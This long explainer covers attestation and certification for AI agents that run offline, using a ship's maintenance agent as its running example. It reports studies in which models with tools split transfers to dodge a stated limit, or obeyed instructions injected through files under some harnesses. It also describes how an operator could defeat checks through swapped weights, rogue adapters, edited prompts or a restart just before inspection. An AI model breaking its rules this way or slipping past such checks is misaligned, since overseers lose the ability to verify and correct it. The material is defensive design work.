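# Hardware certification of AI agents, and agents that run locally without a network

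## What is to be certified, and why a local agent is hard to check

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model reads a task, calls a tool (such as a file search, a database query or a command to a machine), receives the result as text, and continues this way until the task ends. The model often runs in a data centre, where the company operating it can monitor all its inputs and outputs. The same kind of agent can also run without a network connection on a laptop, a factory server or a ship, where no developer, regulator or auditor can monitor it remotely.

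Hardware certification is one proposed way to check a local agent, and it combines two signed statements. The first comes from a security component in the device, which records what software the machine loaded and signs a report of it. This component is either a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) chip or a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated region of the processor. The second comes from an outside body, which tests exactly that software and signs a statement of how it behaved. Together, they give someone who never saw the agent at work some reason to trust it. The second kind of statement exists mostly as prototypes and proposals from 2025 and 2026.

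For example, a ship might run a maintenance agent on a workstation in its engine room. The agent reads temperature and vibration logs, searches the engine manuals, writes work orders for the crew and can change a few settings, such as the speed of a cooling pump. If the ship spends 30 days at sea without a link to shore and the agent takes 200 actions a day, it will take 6,000 actions before anyone ashore can look at one.

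Five parties have a stake in those actions. The developer assembled the agent and sold it. The certifier tested it and signed a certificate. The holder is the shipping company with its crew, which owns the workstation and could open the case. The hardware vendor made the chip whose reports everyone else relies on. The inspector comes aboard in port, perhaps for an insurer, and wants to know whether the agent that ran for the past month was the one named in the certificate. The holder may be honest, but it may also have a motive to tamper with the agent, for example if the agent orders more maintenance than the company wants to pay for.

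### The agent is more than the model

An agent's conduct depends on more than its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The inference software uses the weights to generate text. The system prompt gives standing instructions that the model reads before any task. The harness is the software that feeds the model its context, runs its tool calls and repeats these steps until the task ends. Conduct also depends on the tools (on the ship, a log reader, a manual search, a work-order form and the pump control), the permissions that limit them, the memory that the agent carries from one task to the next, and the reference documents it consults. All these parts, including the weights, make up the *agent configuration*.

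Access to tools can by itself change whether a model follows its rules. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the weights, prompts and rules fixed and changed only whether the model had tools. They gave two downloadable models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and an explicit ban on splitting payments to get round it. In their worked example, when asked to move $2,000, the model without tools replied that the sum exceeded the limit, while the model with a transfer tool sent $1,000 twice. Over the whole experiment, Llama never gave rule-breaking advice in text, but with the tool it broke the rule, or tried to, on 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that disguised the transfer as an internal adjustment.

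The contrast is slightly weaker than it appears. A model without a transfer tool cannot make a transfer, so the text condition could only detect bad advice. Mistral did give bad advice, in up to 18% of cases in some categories, although the paper's abstract reports perfect compliance for both models. In the worked example, when the simulated bank blocked violations, the model tried to send the full $2,000 at once instead of splitting it. This is odd because random sampling was off and the input was the same, so its first move should have been the same in both versions.

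Still, *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a larger test, points the same way. It gave five models 2,304 prompts and found that they refused some requests in chat but carried them out through a tool. In the worst case, this happened with 66% of the requests refused in chat. The internal signal that accompanies refusals was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models, but restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of them. So the tool setting seems to do more than suppress a refusal that would otherwise have happened.

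The harness matters about as much. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) contains 128 tasks in which a file, message or plug-in that the agent handles includes a hostile instruction. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the hostile instruction in 54.7% of runs under the OpenClaw harness, 23.8% under Hermes and 12.6% under Nanobot. The safest of the four models also depended on the harness. It was GLM-5.2 in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 in the other two. Another language model graded the runs and disagreed with rule-based checks on about one attack outcome in ten, which is unlikely to account for the fourfold gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot. If a certifier tested GLM-5.2 in Nanobot and a shipping company then ran it in OpenClaw, the company would be using a different agent from the one that was tested.

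An agent's measured ability also depends on its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public set of unfamiliar puzzle games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves and summarised old history instead of discarding it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a wide spread too. In its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the newer model's best score was 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% under one that used OpenAI's context features. An agent certified as unable to do something may therefore be able to do it with a better harness.

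In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, its maker xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had accidentally been included in the system prompt, not the underlying model. This explanation comes from xAI itself and is convenient for the company. One person with a text editor could make such a change in a minute.

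The agent's behavior also depends on its environment, which is outside the configuration. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes an agentic system as a model M, a harness H and an environment E. On the ship, E is the engine, the sensor readings and whatever the crew types. A certifier can state which environments it simulated, but it cannot certify the one the agent will encounter at sea.

### Four activities that people run together

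Checks on software rely on two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash function, which computes a short number of fixed length from a file. With the common SHA-256 function, this number, called a hash, has 256 bits whether the file is one line of prompt or 40 gigabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. A checker can therefore compare two hashes instead of two large files. However, a mismatch shows only that the files differ, not whether the difference is a corrected spelling mistake or a sabotaged instruction.

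A digital signature ties a file to a signer. The signer produces the signature with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the private key signed exactly these bytes. A publisher can cover many files with one signature by signing a list of their hashes. According to *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026), the signature shows that the files come from an authorised publisher and have not changed since signing. It does not show that they are the latest version or that their contents are true. In the paper's trial on a small Raspberry Pi computer, a correctly signed set of documents with planted falsehoods passed every signature check.

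These tools make it easier to distinguish four jobs whose names are used loosely and interchangeably. *Evaluation* is testing. For example, the certifier runs the agent on simulated engine faults and records what it does. This gives evidence about the agent's behavior, but only for the configuration tested and only in situations that someone thought to simulate.

*Attestation* is the narrower task of establishing what a particular machine has loaded. The reference document is *RFC 9334* from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. It divides the work among an attester, which produces evidence about itself, a verifier, which appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party, which uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester. The workstation would be the attester, the inspector's software the verifier, and the inspector the relying party.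 Attestation does not assess how an agent behaves, so a dangerous agent will pass if its files are the expected ones.

In *certification*, a third party signs a *behaviour certificate*, a statement that a named configuration passed named tests under stated conditions. The signature puts the certifier's reputation behind facts that an inspector with an afternoon in port cannot establish alone, but it adds no new facts about the agent. An *audit* examines the records of what the agent did between one port and the next. It is the only one of the four that concerns the voyage itself, and it is only as reliable as those records.

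Matching hashes can link the first three. If the certifier hashes the configuration it tested, and the workstation attests to the same hashes, the test results apply to the software on the ship. Without attestation, the certificate may describe a different agent from the one on board. If nobody has evaluated the agent, attestation only tells the inspector which untested software the workstation is running.

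### What a provider sees, and what goes missing at sea

When an agent runs through a provider's servers, every instruction and response passes through machines that the provider controls. The provider can keep logs, run classifiers (programs that flag suspicious content), and cut off access in the middle of a task. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how oversight could use this control. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them, and it considers three ways of getting that information.

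An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs that shows a bank or a website that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. The label could link to an "agent card" listing test results, tools, permissions and the people responsible. Real-time monitoring suits clear-cut breaches, such as use of a forbidden tool or a leak of sensitive data, because the monitor has to decide immediately. The provider might then pause the action until the user confirms it, much as a bank holds a suspicious payment. Activity logs are suited to slower harms and to working out afterwards what went wrong. A provider can monitor activity without keeping logs, and some cloud providers had already agreed to do this for certain business customers, whose traffic they still scanned for abuse.

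These controls work because the provider runs the system. On the ship, nobody ashore receives the log, no outside classifier checks the agent's output, and nobody can revoke its access on day 12. The holder could install a local log file, a guardrail program that blocks certain actions, and a licence that expires, but all of them would be on the holder's own machine, with nobody independent to operate them.

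Chan and colleagues discussed this gap in a section on decentralised deployments, where users run downloadable agents on rented computers or their own hardware. They proposed two substitute checkpoints. Companies that rent out computing power could ask very large customers to prove that they have visibility measures. Providers of tools and services, such as financial institutions, could turn away agents without a trusted identifier. Chan and colleagues acknowledged drawbacks to both. If a handful of cloud companies monitored their customers, they would in effect be monitoring much of society. An agent can also get round an identifier check by using a website the way a human would.

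Neither checkpoint helps much with the engine room. One workstation is far too small to stand out as a large deployment, and the company that would have to report it is the holder. The agent's tools are a folder of manuals and a pump, neither of which is an online service. However, the paper also suggests that tying an identifier to a particular agent may require cryptographic methods like those in software attestation, and that independent bodies may have to certify the identifiers, as certificate authorities do for websites. Hardware certification applies that suggestion to cases where no provider, cloud company or online service is involved.

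### Five degrees of disconnection

"Offline" covers a range of situations that leave an overseer with different means of oversight. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis sort them into five regimes, C0 to C4, by where the model runs and how updates reach it. They present the scheme as their own proposal, not an established standard, and both work for a company that sells software in this area. The right-hand column below is an inference from comparing the regimes with the oversight measures of Chan and colleagues.

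| Regime | Connection | What an outside overseer loses |
|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Permanent link; the model runs in the cloud, wholly or partly | Nothing yet: the provider sees inputs and outputs and can stop the agent |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach; the model runs locally, with the cloud as fallback | Automatic sight of requests that the device handles itself |
| C2, offline-capable | The model runs locally; the device synchronises from time to time | Live monitoring and immediate cut-off; logs and revocations wait for the next synchronisation |
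| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way link; signed files arrive over approved channels or media | The routine reply: updates can go in, but no regular report comes out |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection; people carry every transfer by hand | Every remote channel; somebody has to visit or carry a file |

The steps between levels are uneven. C0 and C1 can have identical network links and differ only in where the computation happens, so the provider loses its automatic view of the agent well before the agent loses its connection. At the other end, an agent behind a one-way gateway that lets data in but physically cannot let any out counts as C3. An authority could send a revocation notice through the gateway but would never learn from the device whether it took effect.

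The ship belongs in C2 if the workstation connects to a network in port, and in C3 if the company allows only signed files on approved media. In either case, the inspector is effectively dealing with an air-gapped machine for the 30 days between ports.

The main threat changes along the same scale. In the connected regimes, it is data leaking out over the network. At C3 and C4, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis argue, the decisive risks are the supply chain for updates, removable media, covert channels and insiders. Most of their safeguards help an honest operator keep bad files off the device, but for an inspector, the most important insider may be the operator.

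### Disconnected products, and who checks them

Such deployments are already on the market. In February 2026, Microsoft expanded its range for customers who want no link to its cloud, as its executive Douglas Phillips announced in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*. Azure Local, which brings Microsoft's cloud management software to the customer's own servers, can now run without a cloud connection, and so can a local version of the company's email and document servers. Foundry Local, which runs AI models on site, now supports large models that handle images as well as text. Microsoft put the first two on sale worldwide but offered the large models only to "qualified customers".

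The control plane, the software that manages the machines and applies policy to them, runs in Microsoft's cloud in the connected version of these products and on the customer's premises in the disconnected version. Policy is still enforced in the disconnected version, but under the customer's control. The announcement is evidence that the products exist, but it contains little information about how people use them. Phillips wrote about models, not agents, and did not give the number of customers.

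Microsoft followed with security advice in September 2026. *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* says that a disconnected site cannot rely on live attack detection, policy updates or revocation from the cloud, so it has to do its own checking. The customer now has to make decisions about trust that a cloud provider used to make. Risky operations should wait unless the hardware can protect the model and its data and supply acceptable evidence.

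Before anyone releases model weights, keys or data to such a machine, Microsoft wants two things checked. The first is whether the platform is in an approved state, which attestation addresses. The second is *provenance*, the record of where a component came from and how it was built, which should show that the weights, tool descriptions, agent definitions and search indexes come from a build system that the verifier trusts. Both checks are needed because an untampered workstation can load a doctored engine manual, and a workstation with an altered operating system can hold a genuine one.

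The advice names three groups who would rely on this evidence: customers who want to contain a model's behaviour, publishers who want to protect their models from theft, and integrators who check the supply chain. It does not include an outside inspector. The publisher's position is the closest to the inspector's, because it also has reason to doubt the customer, but the publisher can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until it receives satisfactory evidence. The inspector boards after the agent has already taken 6,000 actions, and can withhold only permission for the next voyage.

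## How a chip reports what software it is running

The inspector who boards in port wants to know what software the workstation loaded, but the holder controls everything on its screen. The TPM gives the inspector a source that the holder cannot simply edit. However, the TPM cannot examine the disk or the processor's memory. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (the IETF's RFC 9334) that it collects nothing by itself, so another component has to send it values. Attestation therefore begins with a rule about which component sends what to the TPM, and when.

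### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Built-in firmware starts a boot loader, the boot loader starts the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else, including the agent. In *measured boot*, each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. An altered kernel could send false values once it is running, but by then the boot loader has already sent the altered kernel's hash to the TPM.

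The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only *extend* the register, an operation that TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification from the industry group that defines the TPM, describes as follows:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means that the measurement is appended to the old value.

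Suppose, for example, that H divides a four-digit number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00, and the measurements are 41 for the boot loader, 27 for the kernel and 68 for the agent's software. The table shows the register after each step for a correct start, for a start with an altered kernel whose measurement is 90, and for a start with the boot loader and kernel measured in the wrong order.

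| Step | Correct start | Altered kernel | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H(0041) = 41 | H(0041) = 41 | H(0027) = 27 |
| 2 | H(4127) = 53 | H(4190) = 19 | H(2741) = 25 |
| 3 | H(5368) = 33 | H(1968) = 28 | H(2568) = 46 |

Each step builds on the result of the previous one, so the altered kernel changes the final value from 33 to 28 even though the agent's software is the same in both cases. The order of the measurements matters because the old value and the measurement occupy different places in the number that goes into H.

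This toy function has a weakness that a real hash function must not have. The altered kernel leaves the register at 19. Once running, it could extend the register with 93 to reach 53, the correct value for that step, because 1993 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 53. The agent's measurement would then bring the register to 33, the same value as with an unaltered kernel. Anyone can find 93 by trying a hundred numbers, but no such search is practical with SHA-256. Arthur and Challener describe extending as a one-way calculation in *Platform Configuration Registers*, so software cannot remove a measurement. Only a restart clears these registers, after which the firmware begins measuring again.

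Measured boot records an altered kernel but does not stop it from running. A separate feature, secure boot, prevents code without an approved signature from starting.

Starting a real computer involves many more measurements. *PCR Boot Events*, from the open-source networking project strongSwan, lists 136 for one PC running Ubuntu Linux. The measurements cover settings as well as programs. For example, the boot loader in systemd, a widely used set of Linux system software, measures the options it passes to the kernel.

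The registers follow a convention that Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) set out for routers and similar equipment in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. Most come in pairs, with an even-numbered register for code and the next one for its settings. Registers 0 and 1 cover the firmware, 4 and 5 the operating system's loader, and 8 and 9 whatever that loader measures. Register 10 holds measurements made by the operating system itself, so it is the natural place to record measurements of any agent files that need measuring. Spreading measurements over several registers lets a manufacturer update one class of software without changing the values for the others.

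No earlier stage can measure the firmware code that takes the first measurement. This code is a *root of trust*, which TCG defines as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. If this code records a false hash of the next stage, every later measurement is unreliable.

### The signed quote

The TPM reports its registers in a signed statement called a *quote*. The inspector's software first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the holder cannot present an old quote as a new one. According to Broken by Design's tutorial *TPM2 Quote*, the quote's fields include the name of the signing key, data supplied by the caller (here the nonce), a clock reading with restart counts, a firmware version, the list of registers covered and a single hash of their contents. The TPM signs these fields with an attestation key, whose private half never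 leaves the chip. The workstation returns the quote with a log of the individual measurements.

As the verifier, the inspector's software then makes five checks:

1. It follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to the chip vendor or device manufacturer.
2. It checks the signature on the quote.
3. It checks that the quote contains the nonce it sent.
4. It replays the log, extending an imaginary register with each entry, and compares the result with the signed hash.
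5. It compares each log entry with a *reference value*, the hash of the approved version of that component.

The registers alone would be of limited use, because a final value of 28 does not show which component changed. The log does show this, but it sits in ordinary storage where the holder can edit it. Checking both exposes the change whether or not the holder edits the log. If the holder leaves the log of the altered start alone, it reads 41, 90, 68. Replaying it gives the signed value of 28, but the kernel's entry, 90, does not match its reference value. If the holder changes the 90 to 27, every entry matches its reference value, but the replay gives 33 instead of the signed 28.

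The certificate chain shows that the key belongs to a real chip. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what holds a public key. Usually, the manufacturer signs a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the device's hardware. The verifier stores the manufacturer's own public key and can use it to recognise any of that manufacturer's devices, including ones it has never encountered.

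However, the shipping company might own a second, untouched workstation of the same model and present that machine's quote instead. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company wants to admit its own laptops to its network but not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The inspector therefore needs a record, made before the voyage, of the engine-room workstation's key. Even then, the check works only if the vendor protects its keys and nobody extracts the chip's private key, and attackers have sometimes broken such protections.

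### Who supplies the evidence, and in what format

The RATS architecture adds two roles to the attester, verifier and relying party. An *endorser* vouches for the hardware, usually by signing the device's certificate. A *reference value provider* supplies the hashes of approved software. A router's manufacturer typically fills both roles. A local agent would need a different organisation for each, because the chip vendor has never seen the agent and only the certifier knows which configuration it tested.

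The verifier's owner also sets an appraisal policy, which determines what counts as a match. The policy might require one exact hash for the agent's weights but accept any of three kernel versions. A common format for reference values would help the certifier supply every inspector at once. The main candidate, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, was still a draft in early 2026, according to the IETF's listing, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

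Evidence can reach the relying party by two routes. In the *passport model*, the workstation sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows it to anyone who asks. In the *background-check model*, the workstation gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The shipping company could get a passport from a verifier ashore before departure, but the passport would describe the machine as it was in port. An inspector with a laptop can act as both verifier and relying party, and needs no connection to shore if the laptop already holds the certificates and reference values.

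RFC 9711 defines a common format for these messages, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). As Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, describe it, a token is a signed list of named claims, written either as readable text or in a compact binary form. After the check in port, the contents of a token for the workstation might look like this, with invented values:

```
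{
  "eat_nonce": "q7Xw2LrT9dKm",
  "ueid": "AgBc3kT9aQ",
  "uptime": 2592000,
  "bootcount": 212,
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "measres": [["ship-boot", [["kernel", "success"],
                             ["agent", "fail"]]]]
}
```

The "ueid" is a permanent serial number. The machine has run for 2,592,000 seconds, or 30 days, since its 212th start. The last entry records the verifier's comparisons with the reference values, in which the kernel matched but the agent did not. The debug status matters because a debugging tool can change a program in memory without changing the file that the kernel hashed. A status of "disabled" means that debugging may have been enabled earlier in the voyage, which "disabled since boot" rules out.

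The format also has a claim for certifications that a device has received, which might suit a behaviour certificate. The claim contains an address from which the recipient downloads the certificate, so an inspector without a connection would need a saved copy. A token in the correct format does not prove that the hardware is secure, because Lundblade and colleagues allow implementations that protect the signing key with only ordinary software.

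### Hardware that also runs the agent

A TPM reports on software that runs on the main processor. After the measurements, someone with administrator rights may still be able to read or change the agent in memory. A TEE removes much of this exposure by running the software inside an isolated region that the operating system and the administrator can't reach. A remote verifier can also check which code is running there. This isolation matters more on the ship, where the administrator works for the holder, than it would on a machine whose owner the inspector trusted.

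TEEs differ mainly in how much they enclose. The table follows the comparison in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents.

| Type | What the hardware isolates | Suitability for an agent | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave (Intel SGX) | Selected parts of a program | Keys, prompts and other small, sensitive parts; protected memory is tight for a whole agent | Small components that need strong isolation |
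| Confidential virtual machine (AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX) | A complete virtual machine with its own operating system | The model server, harness and tools together | Cloud servers |
| Secure world (Arm TrustZone) | A separate "world" on the processor, with a fixed division | Small models, or narrow parts of a larger system | Phones, vehicles, clinical and other embedded devices |
| Realm (Arm CCA) | A virtual machine on newer Arm processors | Potentially a whole agent, shown mainly in research prototypes | Newer Arm servers and edge devices |

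A wider boundary is easier to use but means trusting more code. A developer can move an existing agent into a confidential virtual machine with few changes. But the hardware does little to separate the components inside the machine, so a flaw in the log reader might let an attacker reach the pump control. An enclave containing only the permission checks would be easier to examine, but the model and most of the harness would remain outside it.

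A TPM can also be a program running inside a TEE, so a device can have a TPM without a separate chip for it. Trusted Firmware-A's *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)* describes a proof of concept in which the TPM runs in an Arm processor's secure world.

The machines most likely to work offline have more limited options for reporting their software. Laptops and workstations commonly have a TPM, which Windows 11 requires, but Intel began dropping SGX from its consumer processors in 2021. AMD offers SEV-SNP and Intel offers TDX on server processors. A robot or edge box with an Arm chip is more likely to have TrustZone, which was designed for small trusted programs and does not extend to the memory of a separate graphics card. A ship could carry a server that runs a confidential virtual machine, but an ordinary engine-room workstation would probably have only a TPM.

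### Including the accelerator

Most large models run on a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator with its own memory. A TEE in the main processor does not protect that memory, so the weights and the agent's working text lose the TEE's protection when they move to the GPU.

Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU has a mode that extends the TEE's boundary to include the GPU. The TEE in the main processor encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which keeps it in a protected region of its own memory. The GPU relies on TDX or SEV-SNP in the main processor to help secure the system, so a verifier needs evidence about both components.

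RFC 9334 describes a large router in which each circuit board produces evidence about itself, and a main board collects the evidence and sends the complete set to the verifier. A processor could collect a GPU's evidence in the same way, and an EAT can carry it as a nested part. The verifier would still have to check each part separately, because a claim that debugging is off in the main processor, for example, does not cover the GPU.

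Protecting the computation seems to slow servers only modestly. In their survey, Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which the protected GPU mode reduced throughput by 4% to 8%, so a system that normally generates 100 words a second would generate 92 to 96. For models running on devices with Arm CCA, they cite an overhead of 22%. They caution that both figures apply to particular workloads. The benchmarks mostly used models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the GPU slowdown shrank as the system processed more requests together. A single agent in an engine room sends few requests at once, so it might not benefit from this. Purely cryptographic methods of protecting the computation have far higher overheads, of 100 to 10,000 times.

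Most of this research aims to hide data from a cloud operator. The inspector needs to detect any change to the weights or the computation, but it would not matter if the shipping company could read the weights. An older system called Slalom is closer to this goal. It sends the large matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU and uses a TEE in the main processor to check the answers. According to Forough and colleagues, it ran at close to the GPU's normal speed, but that result comes from early work on neural networks, not from tests of today's agents.

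Without such a system, a workstation with a TPM can record the hash of the weights before copying them to the GPU. The TPM's signed report, called a quote, will not show whether the weights changed afterwards.

### Tying a quote to an action

A quote describes the software on a machine, but the inspector also wants to know what work orders and pump settings the software produced. An agent can keep a signed record of its actions, though the signature only shows which key signed the record. If someone has replaced the agent, the replacement may use the same key to sign a false record.

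*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes *output binding*, which ties a TPM's quote to the outcome of an agent's action. When the agent completes an action, the software hashes the outcome and combines the hash with a fresh nonce. It puts the result in the quote's field for caller-supplied data, where the nonce alone would normally go. The TPM then signs the registers and this value together. If the agent sets the cooling pump to 70% and someone later edits the record to 50%, the record will no longer match the quote.

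The technique is well established. Intel's SGX reserves a field in its reports for this purpose, and a system called Keylime repeatedly checks servers by comparing their quotes with reference values. Sokolov's contribution is to apply the technique to records of an agent's actions and to give reviewers a small set of verdicts. One part of the verdict classifies the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The other part concerns the machine. "Attested" means the evidence is fresh and matches the reference values, "contested" means it does not match, and "expired" means it is out of date. An action can therefore be authorised but contested, for example if the record looked proper but the machine had loaded the wrong model.

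Sokolov tested the idea in four cases on one developer's computer, using swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated startup filled registers 0 to 3, with register 3 holding a value that represented the model.

| Case | What Sokolov changed | What the check found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing: approved state and fresh nonce | Valid signature, matching registers | Attested |
| B | Extended register 3 with a different value, to represent a swapped model | Valid signature, but registers differ from the reference values | Contested |
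| C | Presented the quote from case A in answer to a new nonce | The nonce does not match | Expired |
| Binding | Presented a forged outcome with the quote from case A | The outcome does not match the signed data | Rejected before any verdict |

All four came out as designed. This shows that standard TPM tools can carry out the whole procedure, but it is weak evidence that the system resists attack, because each failure follows almost directly from how signatures and registers work. Nobody tried to defeat the system in any other way.

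Sokolov states the experiment's limits. The TPM was an emulator, so the experiment did not test the security of real hardware. The value in register 3 was a stand-in rather than the hash of an actual model file, and the action record was synthetic. The verifier was minimal and did not check certificates back to a manufacturer. The mapping between Sokolov's verdicts and the IETF's draft formats is provisional. The run also tested only one way of reaching each verdict. For example, "expired" should also cover lapsed certificates, but case C tested only an old nonce. Every record was authorised, so the experiment covered three of the nine possible combinations of permission and machine state. Sokolov kept the scripts and results, which were available on request, and planned to publish them with a later study on real hardware.

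The link between the quote and the agent has another weakness, because the TPM signs whatever value its caller supplies and cannot check where it came from. If a crew member with administrator rights could request a quote, that person could write a false work order, hash it, and have the TPM sign the hash alongside correct register values. To prevent this, the approved software would have to let only the agent's recorder request such quotes, and the measurements would have to cover the software that enforces this rule.

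The inspector also cannot settle doubts about an output by running the model again. Many agents choose their words partly at random, so the same input may produce different answers. Repeating an answer would require a record of the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. Even then, a GPU may add numbers in a different order between runs, and rounding can make the totals differ slightly. Output binding shows that a particular output was paired with a particular machine state, but not that the model would produce it again.

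At sea, the workstation would also need a source of nonces, because each of the month's 6,000 actions requires a fresh one and the inspector is ashore. Clocks or shared time markers could replace nonces, but each has its own problems on a disconnected machine.

### What a valid quote establishes

If the inspector requests a quote in port and it passes all five checks, the inspector has good evidence that the genuine TPM registered for this workstation signed the register values after receiving the nonce. The log is consistent with those values, and every measured component matches an approved version. The workstation therefore loaded the approved software the last time it started, at least among the components it was set up to measure.

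A quote identifies only the software loaded the last time the workstation started. The holder could therefore run an altered agent for 29 days, restart the workstation with the approved one on the last night, and present a valid quote in the morning. If the inspector had a quote from the previous port, comparing the restart counts would show whether the workstation had restarted during the voyage, but not whether the cause was a power cut or an attempt to hide the altered agent.

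A valid quote also describes what the machine loaded, which may differ from what is in its memory now. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can change its behaviour without loading a new file. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of running programs outside their procedure because it makes the problem considerably larger. A TEE reduces this risk by keeping the operating system out, but a flaw in the software inside it would still let an attacker take control after the measurement.

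All these conclusions depend on parties that the inspector cannot check from the ship. Sokolov observes that with attestation, the inspector has to trust the hardware vendor about its chips instead of trusting the shipping company about its software. Evaluation is still needed to determine whether the approved agent behaves well.

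## Which parts of an agent have to be measured

A valid quote covers only the components that the workstation is configured to measure. If these include the kernel and the weights but not the system prompt, the holder can rewrite the prompt and the inspector's checks will still pass. Someone therefore has to go through the agent's configuration part by part and decide which parts to measure.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish a model's identity, which a hash of the weights can establish, from an agent's identity, which also depends on its system prompt, tools and credentials. They argue that most identity-related weaknesses arise at the agent level, because an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or misuse a tool without changing the model.

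### Weights and the software that runs them

Local devices often run a *quantised* model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes the file's hash and, perhaps only slightly, the model's outputs. If the certifier tested the 16-bit version, the results do not automatically apply to the 4-bit version on the ship. The simplest solution is to test and hash the exact file that the ship will use.

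An *adapter* is a small extra file that adjusts a model's weights when the software loads it. The shipping company could add an adapter trained to postpone expensive repairs and leave the 35-gigabyte file untouched, so that its hash still matches. The list of measured parts should therefore include every adapter. If the approved configuration has none, the list should record that, and the software should refuse to load any.

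The inference software needs a hash of its program files and another of its settings. The settings include how randomly the software chooses words and how much text the model can take in at once. If someone halves the text limit, the software may cut off the oldest text, which could include the safety instructions. The harness's program files and settings need hashes too, since changing two harness settings tripled a model's score in OpenAI's tests on puzzle games.

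### Instructions, tools, documents and memory

The system prompt is easy to hash if it is a fixed file, but many harnesses assemble it from a template, filling in the date, the ship's name or a list of tools. If one of those values comes from an unmeasured settings file, anyone who can edit that file can add an instruction to the prompt. The measurement should cover the settings file too, or the harness should accept only harmless values, such as a valid date.

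Each tool consists of a program and a description that the model reads to decide when to use it. If the measurement leaves out the program, a tool described as a log reader could also change the pump speed. If it leaves out the description, someone could edit the description of the work-order form to say it is only for emergencies, and the agent would stop ordering routine repairs. Permissions are usually a short file of rules, such as one that lets the agent set the cooling pump between 40% and 90%. Unless the measurement includes a hash of that file, the agent could run with limits that nobody approved.

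Someone who alters the reference documents can mislead the agent without changing its software. Raising a bearing's temperature limit from 85°C to 105°C in the engine manual would be enough to delay a repair. The agent may search an index built from the manuals instead of the manuals themselves, so the index needs its own hash.

Memory is harder to measure because the agent is supposed to change it. Forough and colleagues distinguish the text the model is currently working on, a searchable long-term store, records of past sessions, and the weights with their adapters. The certifier can hash the weights, the adapters and the starting contents of the long-term store before the voyage, but it cannot know in advance what the store should contain on day 20.

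### How two models can share one hash

An agent consists of many files. A careless method of combining their hashes can give two different agents the same identity, even if the hash function is sound.

The security firm Trail of Bits found an example when Meta hired it to audit Private Processing, the system that summarises WhatsApp messages with a language model. The system's designers published a hash for each folder of weights and prompts so that reviewers could check the folders. According to *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the system hashed the contents of each file, sorted these hashes alphabetically by filename, and hashed the resulting list. The list did not include the filenames themselves.

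The same scheme on the ship would allow the following substitution, in which H is the hash function and the agent always loads the file named "model".

| | Folder the certifier tested | Folder on the ship |
|---|---|---|
| First file in alphabetical order | "model": approved weights | "archive": approved weights |
| Second file | "spare": other weights | "model": other weights |
| Hash of the folder | H(H(approved) \|\| H(other)) | H(H(approved) \|\| H(other)) |

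The contents appear in the same order in both folders, so the hashes match, but the agent on the ship loads the other weights. The certifier may have paid little attention to the spare file because nothing used it. Hess and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which an engineer hides a malicious file among genuine ones and later renames it so that the system loads it.

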